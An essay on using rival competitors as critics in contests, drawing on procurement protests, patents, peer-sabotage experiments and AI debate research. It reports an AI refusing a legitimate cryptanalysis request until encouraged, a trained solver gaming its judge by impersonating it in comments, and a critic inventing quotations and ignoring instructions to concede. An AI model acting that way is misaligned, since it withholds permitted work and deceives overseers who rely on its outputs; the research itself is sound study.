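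The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Cryptographers had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's structure had one that an attacker could find. For the smallest version of HAWK, the symmetry reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

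HAWK's larger versions are still impractical to break. Its designers could have restored its original security by doubling the size of the keys, but small keys were one of its main attractions. They withdrew it from the competition, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026). The equivalent in the flood contest would be a plan that becomes too expensive to compete once its pumps are replaced.

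None of the teams with rival schemes found the attack on HAWK, though they had relevant expertise and stood to gain from HAWK's removal. The flaw was found because an AI company wanted to see what its model could do. Nobody knows how hard the rival teams had looked, but the episode is still a good argument for accepting critiques from people who have no entry in the contest.

The AI also nearly missed the attack. Several copies of the model were working together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. When a different researcher asked Claude to look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, it at first refused, saying that people had studied AES too thoroughly for there to be anything left to find. After some encouragement, it found one. Human analysts may also avoid a design that many others have failed to break. If so, years without a published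 attack would partly reflect a lack of effort.

#### Cheap to find, expensive to confirm

The two results took very different amounts of work to confirm. The HAWK attack comes with a program that anyone can run, so a judge can create a key and see whether the program recovers it. The AES attack would need 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, far more than anyone could collect, so a judge can confirm it only by checking the mathematics. Claude found that attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed almost a month to be confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, so an expert would probably have been faster.

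The Hacker News (2026) describes verification as the visible bottleneck. It also reports that five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of a set of easier cryptographic schemes in a test. At $100,000 each, AI attacks on all 69 original post-quantum entries would have cost $6.9 million, which is not much for a standard that billions of people may use. But if many of those attacks were like the one on AES, they would soon overwhelm the experts who had to confirm them. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking critics, whenever possible, for an attack that runs on a small version of the cipher.

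### When a tribunal confirms the flaw

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks a federal contract award for mistakes only if a losing bidder protests, and bidders protest well under 1% of federal contracts. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) reproduces the official figures for the last five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Cases closed | Rulings on the merits | Protests upheld | Protesters who got some relief |
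|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 2,017 | 581 | 85 | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 1,655 | 455 | 59 | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 2,041 | 608 | 188 | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 1,706 | 386 | 61 | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 1,737 | 380 | 53 | 52% |

In a ruling on the merits, GAO decides whether the agency followed procurement law (JD Supra, *January 2026 Government Contracts Legal Update and Podcast*, 2026). GAO made such a ruling in 26% of the cases it closed over the five years, and in 22% in 2025. The rest ended without one, for example because the protester had missed a deadline or the agency had agreed to reconsider.

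The last column includes both upheld protests and cases in which the agency voluntarily corrected the problem, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*. The figures exclude the many protests that companies take to the Court of Federal Claims instead.

#### What the success rate means

The figures don't prove that about half of all protests are justified, because an agency in a hurry may prefer to correct a small or doubtful error rather than wait for a decision. The agency usually has to put the contract on hold during a protest, and GAO can take up to 100 days to decide. The delay also gives some companies a reason to file a weak protest, since a company that is losing a contract it already holds can often keep working and getting paid until the dispute is over.

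In its 2026 defence act, Congress responded to concerns about frivolous protests with a "loser pays" rule that penalises some unsuccessful protesters. In Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), three lawyers from Covington & Burling argue that the problem is exaggerated, since the number of protests has fallen and about half of protesters get some relief. Lawyers who represent contractors have an interest in that conclusion, but the number of protests has in fact fallen.

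A penalty works much like a critic's bond, and it can deter honest protests too. GAO rejects 86% of the protests it rules on, so a company with average chances that expected its protest to reach a ruling would risk a $10,000 penalty only if winning were worth more than about $61,000.

Protests also miss many kinds of bad decisions. GAO checks whether an agency followed the law and the criteria it announced, but doesn't choose the best bid itself. Losing bidders have no reason to complain that the agency is buying something it doesn't need, because they hoped to sell it the same thing.

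### Patents and free riding

Patent offices also rely on competitors to find mistakes. An examiner has limited time to search for earlier inventions, while a competitor may already know of a product or article that shows the invention isn't new. In Europe, anyone can oppose a patent within nine months of its approval, and a panel at the patent office then decides whether to revoke it, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

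Competitors oppose only a few of every hundred European patents. This saves the patent office a great deal of work, because many patents never have commercial value and there is little point in examining those twice. Patents disputed before a judge often turn out to be flawed. In the Unified Patent Court figures discussed earlier, judges revoked or narrowed 33 of 56 patents. Companies choose which patents to fight over, though, so undisputed patents may be flawed much less often.

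Nobody knows how many bad patents go unchallenged. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges argued in a 2004 article, *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents*, that there are good reasons to expect too few challenges. The most obvious is free riding. Suppose ten companies each pay $1 million for the right to use an invention, and proving the patent invalid would cost $2 million. A successful challenge would save the companies $10 million in total, but the company that brought the case would spend $2 million to save $1 million.

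Farrell and Merges also pointed out that a company may not even gain the full $1 million. If its competitors all pay the same fee, they can all raise prices to cover it, so customers bear much of the cost. Getting rid of the patent would then lower prices but add little to the company's profits. The patent's owner, however, stands to lose the fees from all ten companies and can afford to spend far more on lawyers than any one challenger.

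The flood contest has a similar imbalance, but its firms can't pass their losses on to customers. The town can also pay for critiques, which patent offices generally don't do.

### Paying a rival to withdraw

A company that has found a flaw in a competitor's bid can protest, or it can ask to be paid for keeping quiet. In the 1980s and early 1990s, companies that lost US government computer contracts could protest to a special board, and winners sometimes paid them to drop the case. People in the industry called these payments "Fedmail". Robert Marshall, Michael Meurer and Jean-François Richard showed in *Litigation Settlement and Collusion* (1994) that such settlements can help bidders collude, because they let bidders share profits that competition would otherwise have reduced. The government then pays more for its computers and may never learn whether the protest was valid.

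The same thing could happen in the flood contest. Suppose only the second-ranked firm knows that the top-ranked plan has a decisive flaw. If that firm says nothing, the leader wins $100,000. If it files a critique that the judge upholds, the leader gets nothing, and the second firm gets a $2,000 reward and a 60% chance of winning the prize, which together are worth $62,000 on average. Both firms are therefore better off if the leader pays the second firm between $62,000 and $100,000 to keep quiet.

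The town would have to raise its reward from $2,000 to $40,000 to eliminate that range. Lower-ranked firms are even cheaper to buy off. The tenth-ranked firm has almost no chance of winning whether or not it exposes the leader, so it would accept a payment only slightly larger than the reward.

The town can still let critics withdraw critiques without penalty, but it should make every withdrawn critique available to the judge and the other rivals so that someone else can pursue it. The European Patent Office can similarly continue an opposition after the opponent withdraws it.

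That doesn't help if the leader pays the rival before it files anything. But the leader has to know which firm has found the flaw, and approaching the wrong one would reveal that a flaw exists. If several firms have found it, the leader has to pay all of them, and any of them can still take the money and tell a friend at another firm where to look.

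## Experiments with AI critics and weaker judges

In experiments with AI models, researchers can measure how many flaws the competitors missed, because they choose problems whose answers they know and hide those answers from the critic and the judge. This is rarely possible in contests between people.

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so the judge may have gained more from the debaters' quotations than from their criticism. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) studied models trained to win such debates and found that refuting the opponent did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. In newer experiments, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

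### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge recognise wrong answers. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model, acting as critic, then reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches from both sides, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

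The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. A program counts as correct if it passes a hidden set of tests. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. If 60 of 100 plans are sound, such a judge is right 60% of the time without finding a single flaw. F1 measures how well a judge handles one kind of case, such as flawed plans:

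F1 = 2 × (cases found) / [2 × (cases found) + (false alarms) + (cases missed)]

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for sound and flawed plans. The judge who approves everything scores 0.75 on sound plans and 0 on flawed ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.38. A judge who catches 30 of the 40 flawed plans and wrongly rejects 6 sound ones has a macro-F1 of 0.83.

The table lists the five pairs of models. Its last column, calculated from the paper's error counts, shows how many of the wrong answers the judge accepted.

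| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1, one-sided defence → critic | Wrong answers accepted, one-sided defence → critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 0.69 → 0.83 | 61% → 33% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 0.77 → 0.91 | 49% → 22% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 0.62 → 0.77 | 70% → 47% |
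| Programs | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 0.78 → 0.79 | 42% → 42% |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 0.74 → 0.74 | 38% → 43% |

The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs. It had no detectable effect on the other two, where the experiment would probably have detected a gain of three to five points. In the first three pairs, the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones.

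One of the programming problems shows how this happened. The program had to build a tree, a branching diagram, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with n points can't have a total below 2n − 1, but that the program rejected only totals below n. The judge then tested this with a tree of three points and a requested total of 3, found that the program's tree added up to 5, and rejected the program.

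#### How much of the gain depends on the set-up

For the larger Qwen pair, the gain from adding a critic fell from 14 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test of its own, which seems to have made it reject correct programs when no critic was present. The gain fell to 3.3 points when the researchers instead replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. The score with a critic stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, so the gain shrank because the judge's score without a critic rose.

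An AI critic is therefore most valuable to a judge who is much worse than the critic at spotting errors. The town's engineer may know more than any of the rivals, in which case she would use their critiques mainly to save time. Elasky and colleagues didn't measure whether critiques save time. Their judge assessed every answer in full, with or without a critic.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and found that debate improved on one-sided defence in five of eight pairings overall. But part of this advantage arose because the defence made judges do worse. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.68 after reading the proposer's defence, 0.75 after a debate, and 0.75 with the answer alone, so withholding the defence helped it as much as holding a debate.

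#### Why rebuttals made no difference

Giving the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement worked as well as a full debate. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For the larger Qwen models, the shorter format cost about two cents a problem, compared with six cents for the full debate.

Dropping the entrant's reply from the town's contest on this evidence would be risky. The critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer, and both could win. It had no entry of its own and nothing to gain from a false objection, so the proposer rarely had one to expose. One reader of the update objected that this wasn't really adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed.

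### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critique instead of treating it as testimony.

The critics' error counts also measure how often critics find flaws and how often they attack sound entries. The town's example had no such measurements. The critics' figures below are calculated from these error counts.

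| Critic | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the answer alone | Wrong answers it rejected | Correct answers it attacked | Share of approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 73% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 | 0.72 | 78% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 49% | 3% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 47% | 4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 63% | 16% | 19% |

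The town's example assumed that rivals expose 80% of decisive flaws and attack 20% of sound plans. Every AI critic here found a smaller share of flaws, but also made false accusations less often. The last column shows how much a critic's approval lowers the chance that an answer is wrong. For the larger Qwen model, that chance fell from 26% to 9%, but for Opus it fell only from 40% to 26%. Unlike the town's rivals, these critics also had to read every answer.

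The critic was clearly better than the judge in the first three rows, the three pairs where debate helped. All five models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two that didn't help, so that ability alone was not enough.

To see whether judges did any checking of their own, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after a one-sided defence but only 31% after a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that wrongly listed a special rule for zero in the program, and approved it with 99% confidence.

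The experiment can't show whether each condition matters separately, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. No human checked the AI reviewer's labels.

#### A judge who copies the critic

The successful judges may also have checked little. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would have scored 0.86, 0.90 and 0.74 in the first three pairs, and the real judges scored 0.83, 0.91 and 0.77. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of that drop, but the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping".

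Copying the critic works well if the critic gives its honest opinion, but then the sponsor could ask the critic and do without a judge. A contest needs a judge because rivals have reasons to lie, and these experiments don't show how well a judge that copies critics would do when the critics have such reasons.

#### Critics also find flaws in the test

An earlier experiment by the same researchers had poor results for a different reason. On BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, judges who read a debate accepted 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues blame faults in the tasks, and an AI review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for a list covering every day in a range, including both ends, but its tests required nine entries for January 1 to 10. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the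 judge approved them, but they failed the tests.

The researchers used the debates to find and repair such tasks. The town could similarly let firms attack its definition of a decisive flaw before they submit their plans. Once the plans are in, a firm could use a gap in the rules to remove a plan that would have worked.

### Paying the critic to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, made the critic a real opponent. They were trying to fix *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to fool the judge instead of solving the problem. This can happen in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on another model's verdicts.

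The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The experiment therefore rewarded critiques for persuading the judge, whether or not they were true.

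| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. Without a critic, accuracy later collapsed as the solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained these comments. With a critic, the comments did not appear and accuracy stayed near its peak. Stable accuracy matters when nobody knows the correct answers, because developers can't tell when to stop training.

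The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. It often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In preliminary runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Such limits can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

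The way the critic is rewarded explains much of this. Conceding helps the solver win, so it brings the critic almost no reward. If the critic bluffs, it gains whenever the judge believes it and loses nothing otherwise, like a challenger in the town example who posts no bond. The experiment does not show whether penalizing failed critiques would have restored the concessions, and an error-prone judge would leave only a narrow range of workable penalties.

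The solver's rebuttals added nothing with the normal judge but helped when the judge was weaker. After the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level, though its replies became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations. The town should probably keep the entrant's reply, since its value depends on how easily false claims fool the judge, and the town may not know that in advance.

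An honest critic can also have trouble convincing a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of the critic on the correct answers and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. It improved only slowly, although a similar model learned to recognise right and wrong answers well. Knowing that plan 17 will flood may be quite a different skill from proving it to the engineer.

In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions side by side, with no critic, and the one it preferred earned the reward. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Competition between solutions doesn't help if the judge can be misled and no critic points out the flaws.

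### Paying a solver to beat its rival

A sponsor might instead reward a competitor for succeeding where its rival fails. In *Agon*, Beliaev (2026) trained two models this way on hard mathematics problems. One model drafts a solution. The other, the challenger, reads a summary of the draft with the final answer removed, then solves the problem itself. The models swap roles at every training step.

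| Challenger's answer | Draft's answer | Challenger's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right or wrong | 0 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 |

The challenger also gets up to half a point for laying out its answer properly. In a cooperative version, the challenger still reads the draft but gets 2 points for any correct answer. Beliaev tested the smallest model on 300 new problems.

| Training method | Problems solved |
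|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Each model works alone | 30% |
| Challenger reads the draft, no bonus | 46% |
| Challenger reads the draft, bonus for beating it | 61% |

The bonus seems to add 15 points, more than chance in the selection of the 300 problems would explain. But each figure comes from a single training run, so it could be partly due to chance in training. On programming problems, the same comparison gave 29% and 34%, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of that size.

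Beliaev did not reward critique itself. The challenger never has to say what is wrong with the draft, and it could earn the bonus while ignoring the draft. It also can't make the draft fail, so the bonus isn't a removal gain. Beliaev acknowledges that the bonus might work simply by giving more weight to problems the draft got wrong, with no need for competition in any deeper sense. An automatic checker compared every answer with the correct one, so the experiment had no expensive judge whose time it could save.

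The result suggests that rivals could improve their own entries by reading one another's work, but the town prevents this by sealing the plans until the deadline. Elasky and colleagues tried letting two proposers debate, but dropped the format because debaters have no incentive to engage with each other when the judge scores each one only on its own answer. The town's single prize gives firms some incentive to do so, though a very small one with 40 entries.

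### Human judges and AI judges

All the judges so far were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human judges. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judge chose between the two statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

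In the debate group, people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When people heard from one AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. But guessing would give 50%, so the debate group started below chance and would have gained nine points just by guessing again. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which is too few to be sure that the final scores of 58% and 49% really differ.

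AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing. Most of the AI judges could already answer many of the questions without a debate, so they had less to gain from one than people did, but that can't explain Gemma's drop.

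Nobody in this experiment received a reward for good critique, and the researchers assigned each debater a side. The closest equivalent in the town's contest is a rival that has already decided to attack plan 17 and a firm that has decided to defend it.

A more practical lesson from the experiment is that a sponsor who uses a panel, such as a town with three engineers, should have its members write down their rulings before they talk. Combining people's votes after the debate, weighted by their confidence, gave 65% accuracy, and letting people discuss the question afterwards didn't improve on their individual judgements. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In similar panels that didn't have to agree, an outvoted copy gave up its answer 26% of the time when it was right and only 18% of the time when it was wrong. In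 panels of different models, those figures were 19% and 26%, so discussion helped the correct side.

### Do different models miss the same flaws?

Running ten critics costs little if they are AI models, but ten copies of one model may all miss the same flaw. In *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced ten verdicts on each of 350 questions and criticised them before choosing one. Its choices were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a majority vote, a difference of about three questions. On some questions all ten verdicts contained the same mistake, so the model had no correct verdict to choose.

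Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

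Having the same developer raised this agreement by only two to seven percentage points, so choosing critics from different companies might not add much variety. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even across developers, so a sponsor who hires the best critic from each company may get critics that tend to make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Averaging ten would be like averaging 1.3 independent forecasts, compared with 3.6 for ten human forecasts with a correlation of 0.2.

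The Opus critic missed 51% of wrong answers. If a second critic were equally good and its misses were independent of the first's, both would miss the same wrong answer 26% of the time. If their misses had a correlation of 0.77, that figure would be 45%. These figures give only a rough idea of how much a second critic could help, because missing a flaw is not the same as making a bad forecast.

Shared errors affect the judge too. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistake. In all of Elasky's pairs, the critic and judge came from the same developer, which may make the critic's reasoning easier for the judge to follow but may also lead both to miss the same flaws. The researchers said they would test critics and judges from different developers, which would show directly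 whether mixing them exposes more flaws. The error correlations alone can't show this, because a critic that is right only slightly more often overall could still know a particular subject, such as pumps, that the judge doesn't.

### Many entries and rewarded rivals

Some AI systems already choose among many candidates by having a model compare them. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) has one model write many solutions to a problem and judge random pairs of them. It combines the results into a ranking and discards the bottom quarter in each round. *GRACE* (2026) runs a knockout tournament between programs that answer questions about data. The judge must list specific defects in both programs before choosing a winner. If no program is good enough, GRACE uses the judge's comments to revise the losing programs.

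Both systems get criticism before they select, but neither gets it from competitors. In *GRACE*, the judge finds the defects itself, which is the work the town wants to spare its engineer. Giving the judge this work makes sense only when the judge is a cheap AI model.

No published experiment seems to have rewarded several AI entrants for exposing flaws in one another's work before an expensive judge chose among them. Kenton's critic was rewarded, but it had no entry of its own and saw one solution at a time. Beliaev's models submitted entries but had no reward for critique, and Elasky's critics had neither an entry nor a reward. Nobody has measured whether a bond would make a trained critic concede when it should, how much less carefully each of 39 critics would read if they shared the reward, or whether AI entrants would learn not to report one another's flaws.

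An experiment comparing critics with and without a bond wouldn't have to be large. Programming problems with hidden tests could supply the entries, and the researchers could limit how many times the judge consults those tests. About 290 flawed programs in each group would be enough to detect a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of flaws exposed. Most of the expense would come from training the critics under each payment rule. Describing the bond in their instructions wouldn't be enough, since Kenton's critic stopped following its instruction to confirm correct solutions once training rewarded it for attacking them.

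## Sabotage, collusion and entries that are merely hard to attack

A firm that benefits from a competitor's removal benefits just as much when the competitor's plan is good, so it may exaggerate a small fault. Two firms may also agree not to mention serious faults in each other's plans. Even if every firm criticises honestly, the town may choose a plan that survived only because it contained little that could be criticised.

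### Marking a competitor down

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) measured how far people will understate a competitor's work. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted everyone else's finished envelopes and rated the quality of one from each person on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, also counted and rated the envelopes.

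Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output. One version of the bonus contest counted only a supervisor's assessment, while another also counted the competitors' assessments.

| Payment | Envelopes per student | Adjusted by the letter carrier's ratings | According to the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
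| Bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, competitors' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their assessments counted, competitors gave one another 21% less credit than the letter carrier did. They were hardest on whoever was ahead of them. A student who made four more envelopes than their assessor could expect credit for only three more.

Few students told blatant lies. Only nine of about 280 assessments in this version put someone's output at zero. Quality was easier to understate because it is partly a matter of opinion. Even when two students had made the same number of envelopes, one typically rated the other's quality about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did.

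Students also worked less when competitors could mark them down, and made fewer envelopes than students with no bonus. Only 60% of them expected the others to report their output correctly, and this expectation statistically accounted for the whole drop. They answered that question after the work, though, so some may have been explaining their own poor results. The version Carpenter and colleagues published in 2010 again found that a contest raises effort only when competitors can't undermine each other. In the town's case, firms that expect unfair attacks may put less work into their plans, and the town wouldn't see the better plans they could have written.

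Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, found similar behaviour in a creative task. Their 144 participants drew images, submitted them to one of several exhibitions, and scored three other images each round from 0 to 10. When the successful artists in an exhibition shared a reward, many reviewers lowered the scores of people who had chosen the same exhibition. Olckers and Walsh (2024), in *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*, a survey of contests in which competitors help choose the winner, report that reviewers scored direct competitors about the same as everyone else when every successful artist earned a fixed amount.

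*Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, The Conversation's account of the same experiment, reports that 620 outside raters also scored the images. Competition made the images more varied and led reviewers to reject more of them. But the accepted images were no better on average, because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones.

In both experiments, competitors' opinions affected people's pay directly. In the town's contest, the engineer has to uphold a critique first, so sabotage should do less damage. The risk is greatest when she has to rule on a matter of opinion, such as "the embankment is badly designed", which is like a quality rating. A ruling on "the embankment is 40 centimetres too low" is more like a count.

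### Removing the motive

Olckers and Walsh describe three ways to discourage dishonest reports: checking them, paying for truthful ones, and using *impartial* rules. Under an impartial rule, competitors' reports can't change their own chances of winning. *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2024) shows that when the sponsor can't use payments, only an impartial rule can make honesty a best choice in every case.

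Impartiality makes it harder to choose the best competitor. Suppose each person nominates one other person for a single prize. Olckers and Walsh cite a proof by Holzman and Moulin that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a person wins if everyone else nominates them and that the winner has at least one nomination.

Choosing partly at random helps, but only up to a limit. Suppose two people nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ann, has no more than a 50% chance of winning. If Ann withdraws her nomination, an impartial rule can't change her chance, even though she is now the only nominee. So when people may abstain, no impartial rule can guarantee a winner with more than half as many nominations, on average, as the most popular person. The best known rule achieves this limit.

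The town can use a simpler impartial rule because its critics don't vote. After the firms submit their plans, the clerk draws 20 at random as candidates. The other 20 firms can no longer win, and they become paid critics. Candidates may not file critiques. No firm can then affect its own chance of winning by filing a critique, so the removal gain is zero.

This makes the bond much easier to set. The strong judge from the earlier examples upholds 90% of valid critiques and 20% of invented ones. With that judge, a $2,000 reward and a $1,000 cost of preparing an honest critique, any bond between $500 and $8,000 works for every critic. Without the draw, only a bond above $9,500 deterred the second-ranked firm from inventing objections.

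The draw somewhat lowers the quality of the best plan available to the town, because the best of 20 random plans is on average about the second best of the 40. More seriously, if only one rival knows about a flaw in a candidate's plan, there is a 49% chance that this rival is also a candidate and can't report it.

The draw also does not remove loyalty to friends. In a field experiment in India that Olckers and Walsh describe, entrepreneurs tended to rank friends and family higher, especially when the rankings affected who received a business grant. A candidate could also pay a critic to attack another candidate.

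Niemeyer and Preusser suggest a rule that keeps everyone eligible. The sponsor ranks competitors using the others' reports, draws one of the top few at random, and checks whether that competitor would have been in the top few whatever they had reported. If not, nobody gets the prize. Suppose a firm's own reports can move it by at most one place. If the town draws from the top five, only the fifth-placed firm can fail the check, so the town withholds the prize at most a fifth of the time. Drawing from the top ten reduces that maximum to a tenth, but the average winner falls from third place to between fifth and sixth. A town that needs a flood plan may not be willing to risk having no winner or to accept a lower-ranked one.

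*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) offers another option, a statistical test to detect people who rank their peers dishonestly to improve their own position, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The test seems better suited to a class or conference that collects many rankings than to a contest in which each firm files only a few critiques.

### Flooding a strong plan with objections

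If a single upheld critique is enough to remove a plan, and the judge's errors on different critiques are independent, a sound plan's chance of surviving falls quickly as spurious critiques are added.

| Invented objections | Judge upholds 20% of them | Judge upholds 35% | Judge upholds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 33% | 12% | 3% |

A bond large enough to deter one invented objection will also deter five from the same firm, because the firm can gain from removing a rival's plan only once but risks five bonds. In the earlier example, removing the top-ranked plan is worth $36,000 to the second-ranked firm. With the strong judge and a $2,000 reward for each upheld critique, one invented objection is unprofitable when the bond is above $9,500, and five are unprofitable when it is above about $6,600.

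But charging different bonds creates a loophole. If the town asks for $10,000 from the second firm and only $1,000 from the tenth, as I suggested earlier, the second firm could get the tenth to file an invented objection on its behalf, for an average joint profit of about $6,800. The town could prevent this by charging every critic the larger bond, but then the tenth firm would no longer find it worthwhile to file honest critiques.

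Even failed objections take up the entrant's time. The town could limit each rival to two critiques per plan and give the entrant part of any bond a critic forfeits. The limit might exclude a valid third critique, but the rival could choose its strongest two, and other rivals could still file the third.

### When a truce pays

Suppose two of five equally ranked finalists, A and B, each know of a decisive flaw in the other's plan. Nobody else knows about either flaw, and the judge makes no mistakes. Filing a critique costs $1,000 and earns a $2,000 reward. The table shows what each firm can expect to receive, including its chance at the $100,000 prize.

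| | B stays silent | B files |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | $20,000 each | A gets nothing, B gets $26,000 |
| A files | A gets $26,000, B gets nothing | $1,000 each |

The firms face a *prisoner's dilemma*. They do much better if both stay silent than if both file, but each does better by filing, whatever the other does. A truce therefore breaks down if neither can punish the other.

Sealed critiques are essential here. If the town published critiques as they arrived, B could respond to A's attack by exposing A's flaw, which would leave A with $1,000. Fear of retaliation could then keep both firms quiet, at least until the last few hours.

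Firms that expect to meet again can retaliate in the next contest. Suppose they face the same choice each time, and one betrayal means that both will file in every later contest. With a reward of R, betraying the truce gains a firm R + $4,000 now but costs it $21,000 − R in each later contest. If the chance of meeting again after each contest is δ, the truce holds when

δ ≥ (R + 4,000) / 25,000.

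At a $2,000 reward, a 24% chance of meeting again is enough to sustain a truce. If that chance is 90%, the town must offer more than $18,500 to break it. Local engineering firms that compete for the same work every year could therefore keep a truce going fairly easily.

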